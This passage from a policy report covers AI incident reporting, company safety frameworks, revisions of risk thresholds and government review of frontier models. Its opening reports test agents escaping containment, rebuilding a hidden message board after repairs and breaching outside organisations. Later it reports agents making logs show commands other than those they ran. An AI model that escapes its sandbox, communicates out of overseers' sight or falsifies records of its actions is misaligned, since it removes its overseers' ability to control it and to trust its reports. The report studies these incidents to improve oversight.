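After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI closed the routes that the agents had used and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. On 8 July, the agents found another way out through the same service. The repairs had also wiped the agents' message board, and they built a new one by a different method. OpenAI had fixed the problems it could see but had not changed the conditions that drove the agents to look for a way out.

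In September, a model escaped through a mistake in the network settings rather than the July flaw. The Insider counts the 11-day halt that followed as the company's second pause in three months. A new escape so soon after a major repair is a reason to expect more, though the much faster detection suggests that the wider monitoring helped.

A company can check a proposed fix by asking which earlier near misses it would also have stopped. Fixing the specific June flaw would not have prevented the escape on 8 July, but monitoring every test could have caught both incidents. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. If that training works, it should help even when a model finds a route engineers did not anticipate.

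Another general protection is to test models under the conditions in which customers use them, where possible. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI cannot include these in every test, because they might also hide the abilities it wants to measure. When it tests without them, it has to rely more on isolation and monitoring.

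### What companies disclose

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases in which models accessed real organisations during evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

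At least three months therefore passed between the earliest of those tests and the public disclosure. That gap does not show whether Anthropic was slow to notice the breaches or slow to publish them. If Anthropic had noticed and shared the April case promptly, OpenAI would have had reason to examine its own tests before July.

Hugging Face's disclosure shows what companies can gain by comparing evidence when each has part of the explanation. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. Once OpenAI had found the agents' activity, the companies discovered that they had identified the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI system in its records, and the matching credentials made the connection between the agents and the break-in much clearer.

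Underreporting makes a company look safer than it is. In the earlier example, a developer with 12 containment failures a year expected a severe event every 42 years. If its staff recorded only 4 of the 12, the same calculation would give one every 125 years. A rival that recorded all 12 would appear three times as dangerous, even though it had the same risk and better records. Anyone comparing companies by their incident counts needs to know how thoroughly each one looks for incidents.

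Outside investigators can correct a company's account, but their access may be limited. OpenAI restricted Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they looked mostly at the final week. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether the company's planned remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They acknowledge that worries about discouraging future invitations affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

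The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A company that wants to learn from incidents also has to keep records that its models cannot alter. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These were small experiments and easy to spot, and OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

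### Confidential reporting in aviation and AI

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

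The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported the event within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The system collects reports of mistakes that staff might otherwise hide, but because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot be used to measure how often each kind of mistake occurs.

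AI has no comprehensive system for reporting incidents and near misses. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but outsiders cannot tell how much they share. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports, so it misses most incidents that companies don't disclose. Legal reporting duties also have gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

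METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, METR would ideally have independent researchers conduct these investigations, or at least review them. METR has already documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies.

A confidential reporting system would be harder to run for AI than for aviation. Only a few companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess where an incident happened even with the names removed. Companies may also fear giving rivals useful information, and an exact description of an escape could help attackers repeat it. But a report can leave out the technical steps and still state which barrier failed, how long the company took to notice, who decided whether to stop the model, and what later testing showed about the repair. Other developers could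 use those details to check their own barriers.

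## Company committees and the revision of thresholds

At the leading AI companies, a small number of executives and advisers decide what the evidence from tests, releases and incidents means for the next model. They also propose most changes to the thresholds.

### Who decides and who can overrule them

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision, accepts any residual risk, and may decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. The group cannot veto a release. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course.

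Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree. Once they have decided, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

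Google DeepMind has published less about its decision-makers. Its February 2025 framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level only after a corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The framework named three internal councils that might review the company's plans, but not who could overrule those councils.

A board that can reverse a decision is a real check, but it depends on executives to report problems, and it cannot take back help users have already obtained. Requiring prior approval protects the public better. Anthropic requires prior approval from the board and the Trust only in the marginal-risk case.

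### Where judgement does better than a cutoff

A company cannot use a cutoff to weigh mixed evidence, such as the strong virology scores and weak weapons scores that Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's first policy specified many of its tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced this approach with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

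People can also notice that their own method is failing. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but admitted that such judgements were getting harder and were more subjective than it would like. Although no test score required it, Anthropic had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

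### How accurate experts are

Experts in other fields tend to be too sure of themselves. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, asked epidemiologists and ecologists to estimate quantities such as disease rates. Ranges that should have contained the right answer 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, even though the researchers used methods meant to reduce overconfidence.

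Overconfidence does the most damage when a decision requires near-certainty. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless hold, for example, a company needs to be 99% confident that a model is safe before it skips protection. Suppose a committee is right only 95% of the time when it claims 99% certainty. Skipping protection then has an expected harm per model equal to 5 needless holds (0.05 × 100), compared with 0.95 if the company holds every such model.

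Structured expert judgement is meant to correct for this. In Roger Cooke's method, an organiser first asks each expert questions whose answers the organiser already knows. The experts give ranges, and the organiser scores them on how often the ranges contain the truth and how narrow they are. The answers of experts who score well get more weight on the real question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared this weighting with a plain average in 33 studies, using some of the known answers to set the weights and the rest to test them. The weighted judgements did better in 26 of the studies.

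A safety committee could score its members' forecasts in the same way. Members could predict the next model's test results, or how many ways testers will find around a filter in a month, and the committee would soon have dozens of forecasts to check. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy requires this.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned specialists in several fields, including AI, and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their forecasts with what happened. The specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On three other AI benchmarks, the specialists gave the actual results probabilities of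 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%.

The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts that bear more directly on release decisions. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected no model to reach that level before 2030, but later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025.

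Nobody can check the experts' estimates of the risk of an epidemic, but their forecast of the timing was off by about five years. In both studies, experts underestimated how fast AI would improve, so a committee that relied on similar forecasts would make its safety buffers too narrow. A good forecasting record would not settle every dispute, because in the 2022 group, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to how likely forecasters thought human extinction was.

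### Deference and commercial pressure

A committee is more accurate than its members only if they think independently. Suppose five members each have a 70% chance of judging a model correctly. If they vote independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If two of them always vote with the chair, the chair decides every vote, and the committee is right only 70% of the time.

Committee members have a reason to defer to a chief executive who appointed them. Repeated decisions can also lead a committee to accept risks it would once have refused, as happened at NASA with the space shuttle's seals.

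Letting other staff see the reasoning provides some protection. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with the rest of its regular staff, who received the complete version until July 2026. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on alleged breaches of the policy.

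Commercial pressure can reduce the evidence that reaches the committee. In 2025, The Decoder described reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may have been right, since automated tests are faster, but they cannot replace slow laboratory studies.

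The pressure has since grown. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Anthropic's annual revenue had reportedly risen from $9 billion to $47 billion in about five months.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models and design protections. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI, according to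 the Italian news report *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* (Adnkronos).

OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, so the dispute is largely about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

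Specialists who work alongside the people building a model may notice dangers sooner. But some dangers span several subjects, such as a model that breaks into a laboratory's computers to obtain data for a weapon, and each specialist might leave these to another. Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI says Jain does, which puts much of the burden on one executive. The 2025 framework assigns oversight to the Safety Advisory Group and the leader of the safety organisation, so the reorganisation may not have broken any written rule.

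### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI (2025) announced in February 2025 that it would revise its thresholds, two months before it published version 2. In the new version, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in its practical work. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list and replaced safety drills with continuous attempts to defeat the safeguards.

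OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives four reasons for the update. OpenAI expected that its models would soon be able to create a risk of severe harm, so safeguards needed more planning. It was releasing models more often and needed faster tests. More companies were building frontier models, which made it important to share its thinking. It had also learned from its own work and from others. OpenAI said the update set stronger requirements for reducing risk.

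Critics thought OpenAI had loosened its framework. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable protections. This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the 2023 limit applied to a model's score with its safeguards in place, so a very capable model could already have qualified. The larger change was that the Safety Advisory Group's judgement replaced a required score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded important risks and that its list of changes was incomplete, though he acknowledged that other companies did some of the same things.

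In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite, saying that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* adds that the company learned from the attack on Hugging Face that its safety assumptions were too weak.

No new version appears to have come out by the start of December. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn its new training practices into rules. It had tightened many of those practices by then and released Astra at the Critical level, but it can abandon a practice more quietly than a written commitment.

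### Anthropic and the promise to pause

GovAI explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

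The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead.
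- If all the rivals with such models can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If one rival adopts a much better protection at a reasonable cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic needs six months to make a model safe enough and its nearest rival is three months behind. The old promise required a delay of the full six months, while the new one requires three at most, and perhaps none, because a rival that close may count as arriving "soon". Critics can fairly object that the promise now no longer applies when competition makes it most valuable. Anthropic can answer that the public would face the rival's model for the last three months anyway, but that is convincing only if Anthropic's model would add little danger.

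Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it did so in the six-week training delay that InfoCom reported. But the company decides when such a pause starts and how long it lasts.

The July revision, version 3.4, narrowed the AI research threshold. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would stay the same, so the tools would not cross the threshold through acceleration. Anthropic reasons that the old trend would probably continue in that case. But if the shortage ended, progress could double without a new model reaching a gate and triggering a review.

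### When a rival releases with weaker safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. Three conditions then apply:

1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
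3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it also lets the least careful company influence how careful everyone else has to be. If a rival's safeguards stopped 80% of serious misuse, the third condition would let OpenAI reduce the share its own safeguards stop from 99% to 81%. If a newcomer then released a model whose safeguards stopped 60%, OpenAI's minimum would fall to just above 60%.

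The first condition is therefore the more important one, and whether OpenAI can meet it depends on which model attackers use. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year. If they make all of them with the rival's model, 200 succeed whatever OpenAI does. If they make half with each model, 100 succeed with the rival's and 5 with OpenAI's. If OpenAI then lowered its safeguards from blocking 99% of attempts to blocking 85%, 75 would succeed with its model, and the total would rise from 105 to 175. The first condition should rule that out, but OpenAI makes the estimate itself, and it may know little about a rival's users.

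The clause has a reasonable purpose, since strict safeguards may achieve little if attackers can easily go elsewhere. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Trust to use the same argument, whereas OpenAI requires no special approval to use its clause. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common standards so that careful companies do not lose ground, InfoCom reports. Standards that bound every developer would make the clause mostly unnecessary, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

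### Telling evidence from convenience

Three questions help outsiders judge whether a company revised a threshold because of evidence or for convenience. Did the company state its reason before a model reached the threshold? Did the revision tighten some rules as well as loosen others? Can an outsider check the reason?

| Revision | Reason given in advance? | Changes in both directions? | Can outsiders check it? |
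|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Partly; it followed lapses in testing | Yes; looser testing rules, but a new AI research threshold | Largely; Anthropic published the lapses |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes; OpenAI said no model could yet pose severe risks | Yes; fewer tracked risks, but more detailed checks on safeguards | Partly; Mowshowitz found the list of changes incomplete |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes; the feared race had not begun | Yes; no firm promise to pause, but regular Risk Reports | Partly; rivals' protections are hard to judge |
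| Anthropic, May 2026 (new weapons) | Partly; it admitted the fault in April, but may have had test results for its next model | Mainly narrower | Hardly; neither version stated a level of risk |
| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | No; Astra might already have crossed the line | Unknown | Not until OpenAI publishes it |

Anthropic's first revision shows why these questions cannot settle every case. In its 2024 review, the company admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, had left out some basic elicitation methods, and had not designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. The new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed buffer. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable buffer. These arguments are plausible, but the changes also relaxed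 rules that the company had just failed to meet.

A company that expects its models to reach a threshold next year can prepare its reasons for revising it in advance, so a revision made for convenience can still pass all three tests. An honest revision can also fail the first test, because testers often discover that a threshold is badly worded only when a model comes close to it. The company could then apply the old threshold to the model that exposed the problem and the new one only to later models. If it cannot wait to use the new threshold, it could publish the protections each version would require for that model, so that outsiders can see which ones the change removed.

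## Government and outside review

When a company revises its own thresholds, outsiders usually have to trust its stated reasons. Governments and independent bodies can check those reasons, but their influence depends on their powers. The four main forms of review are disclosure, outside testing, audit, and approval before release.

Four kinds of oversight would apply differently to the hypothetical model M, which scored 71 on a test with a cutoff of 60. A disclosure law would make M's developer publish the rules it claims to follow. Outside testers would run their own tests on M and report the results, but the developer could release M anyway. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its rules and whether its safeguards worked as described. Under an approval regime, the developer could not release M until a regulator agreed.

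Only approval requires someone other than the developer to agree. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had correctly applied its cutoff of 60 would find nothing wrong, even if M was already dangerous at a score of 40.

The table shows the main arrangements at the start of December 2026. None of them requires approval before release.

| Arrangement | Kind of review | Who sets the threshold | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a release |
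|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disclosure, some outside testing | Company | European Commission; the public gets a summary | The Commission, usually after release |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Company | Public sees the framework; state gets incident reports | Company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure | Company | Public sees the framework; state gets incident reports | Company |
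| Illinois' SB 315, audits from 2028 | Audit | Company | Auditor | Company |
| UK AI Security Institute | Outside testing | Company | Institute, by agreement | Company |
| US testing by CAISI and the NSA | Outside testing | Government decides which models to test; company decides what is safe enough | Government, in confidence | Company |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testing and audit | Company | Evaluators, within agreed limits | Company |
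| White House accord | Audit | Company | Auditor and board committee | Company |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Disclosure and audit | Mostly the company | Auditors and government | Government, in an emergency |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Industry standards | Member companies | Undecided | Undecided |

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act grants the broadest powers of any arrangement in force. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, a developer writes its own safety framework and normally reports on each new model to the Commission's AI Office before release. It must also bring in outsiders to evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

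This leaves the main judgement to the company. In the document it wrote for the EU and California, OpenAI defines the tiers of risk and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, which gives a regulator specific conditions to check later.

The Commission can disagree with the company, and since August 2026 it has had the power to demand access to a model, make the developer restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A developer with a turnover of 50 billion euros could be fined up to 1.5 billion euros. But developers don't need the Commission's consent to release a model, so the Commission will usually act after people have started using it.

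American states rely mainly on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November 2026. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, and New York will allow 72 hours. Neither law limits how capable a model may be. Illinois will add annual independent audits of compliance in 2028.

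### Government testers without a veto

Government testers can look for dangers themselves instead of relying on the company's account. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release under voluntary agreements. CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

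In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the original draft proposed 90 days and that the White House postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) administers classified tests under the order. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, expects those tests to help determine which models the order covers in practice.

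The administration finalised its testing framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell from his statement whether the government found anything OpenAI had missed. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since an attacker could learn from them, but they could publish the standard a model has to meet.

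Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can examine its models, records and staff practices. They may learn more than a tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks, but the company decides what they can see. OpenAI, for example, limited what outside researchers could examine and publish when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

### Auditors and who pays them

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to set up an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. An external auditor will also check it, and an independent committee of the board will receive reports from both. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)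 notes that the accord does not call for legislation now, only that legislation may make sense "over time".

The accord names no shared auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist.

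They will also work for the companies they audit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied this arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in smoke, but independent checks found that 59% did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

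A claim about an AI safeguard is much harder to recheck than a smoke reading, so AI auditors could be wrong without anybody noticing. That strengthens the case for making their pay independent of the companies they audit. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, which may help keep out incompetent ones, but a competent auditor who fears losing a client can still be too lenient.

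### The planned industry body

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with other large AI companies on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites an unconfirmed report that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

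The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. The AI body would have no government oversight, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its standards. Without compulsory membership, a developer that disliked a standard could leave. Stan writes that the founders had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

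In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a stronger measure, a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

### Bills that would let a government stop a model

Congress had not passed any of its frontier AI bills by the start of December. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Mowshowitz, who had not yet studied the full text, wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill creates an emergency shutdown power but does not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular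 level.

The original bill would also bar states from adding their own duties in these areas. Lori Trahan, one of its two main authors, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Her version would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses while Trump remains president, so the prospects for a new version are uncertain.

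The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying it, but the bill could leave out dangerous systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered. A new model has no such earnings, so it would be exempt on its first day, when the public has the least experience with it.

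Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53. The US government suspended Anthropic's most advanced models in June, but under the bill no other federal agency could suspend a model.

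Review by a judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders. But the word "imminent" could exclude the most important cases. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will help somebody start an epidemic in the next few years may be a good reason to withhold it, even if the harm isn't imminent in the ordinary sense.

In November, Australia's government announced plans for compulsory independent evaluations and a new regulator, the same day it released the findings of a review into an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet published a draft law or specified which models it would cover.

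### How strict drug approval should be

The FDA, which approves medicines in the United States, conventionally asks for trials in which an ineffective drug would have no more than a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. For a trial of a given size, a lower limit keeps out more ineffective drugs but also rejects more effective ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether the same limit suits every disease. They used data on death and disability to estimate the harm from each kind of error, then calculated the limit that would minimise the total expected harm.

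For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few effective treatments, the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times looser than the FDA's standard limit. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, roughly half the standard limit.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake by applying one cutoff to every release. Giving a cyber model only to a few hundred people who repair hospital software can do great good while limiting who has access, so the regulator could accept weaker evidence of safety than it would for a public release. To decide how much weaker, it would need to know the harm from wrongly approving a release and from wrongly blocking one. Isakov and colleagues could draw on records of millions of deaths from known diseases, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted epidemics.

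Even drug trials often miss rare harms. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case. The FDA therefore continues to collect reports after approval and can have a drug withdrawn. This can work because side effects occur in one patient at a time, so the FDA can act on early reports to protect later patients, which it could not do if the first harm were an epidemic.

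### The aircraft regulator that knew too little

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it did not know enough about the aircraft to use that power well. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

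Meanwhile, Boeing had changed MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The new version could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA engineers told the inspector general that they had not known about the change. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

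The FAA also struggled to act on feedback. After the first crash, it estimated that the flaw could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came before the software was ready. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

The FAA had a sensible reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. But they also worked for the company that wanted to sell it. A US House committee's 2020 report on the MAX cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

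An AI regulator would also have to delegate, because it could not repeat every test. It could run the tests that bear on catastrophe itself and require developers to report any later change that might affect the results. A developer can change a model's tools, instructions or filters in an afternoon, so an approval that did not cover such changes could soon be out of date.

### What a reactor's owner must prove

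The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires far more before a nuclear plant can operate. An applicant must analyse possible accidents and prepare security and emergency plans. An independent committee of experts reviews the application, and opponents can ask for a hearing.

Under the newer type of licence, the Commission also sets in advance the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The owner cannot load fuel until the Commission finds that the plant has met every criterion. The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had 398 sets of inspections, tests and criteria. Its owner applied for a licence in 2008, received it in 2012, and got permission to load fuel in August 2022.

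Construction took most of those 14 years, but even the four years before the licence are long enough for many generations of AI models. The list of criteria would suit AI much better than the timetable would. If a regulator and a developer agreed on acceptance criteria before testing began, the developer could not quietly relax them after seeing the scores, and the regulator could not invent new objections to delay a company it disliked. Meeting the criteria would still be weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than for a reactor, because engineers can measure how often a reactor's parts fail.

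### What a regulator can learn that a company cannot

A regulator has no additional catastrophes to learn from beyond those developers already know about. Suppose five developers have each made 20 releases without a catastrophe. Each developer can put a 95% upper bound of about 14% on its risk per release. If the releases were similar enough to combine, a regulator could count all 100 together and lower the bound to about 3%. Both bounds are far too high to justify a release on their own.

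Combining reports of near misses helps more. In the earlier example, a developer had about 1.2 containment failures a year that its monitoring missed. A regulator that collected reports from five such developers would have about six a year to study, so it would learn as much about what happens when monitoring fails in two years as one developer would in ten. It could also stage the same escapes at every company to find out whether a company that reports few incidents has few or overlooks them.

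Governments also know things about attackers and weapons that companies cannot. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. An attacker might also divide a plan among several companies' models, asking one about equipment, another about materials and a third about transport. Each company would see only a question that could be innocent, while an agency with lawful access to alerts from all three might recognise the plan. That access would intrude on privacy, and a legislature would have to limit it.

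Finally, a government can hold every company to the same rule. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may face lawsuits for restricting competition. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### Comparing the three ways to decide

The table compares government review with the two other ways to set and correct thresholds. It assumes that the government can legally obtain evidence from every company, which the U.S. government cannot yet do.

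| | Deployment feedback | Company committee | Government review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Real use, but only of released models | Tests, internal records and plans | Companies' evidence, plus intelligence on attackers |
| Incentives | Set by whoever acts on it | Gains from release; bears part of the harm | Fear of blame, and political pressure |
| Speed | Fast for common faults, too late for catastrophe | Days or weeks | Weeks to years |
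| Expertise | Little needed to spot common faults | Strongest on the model | Strongest on weapons and attackers |
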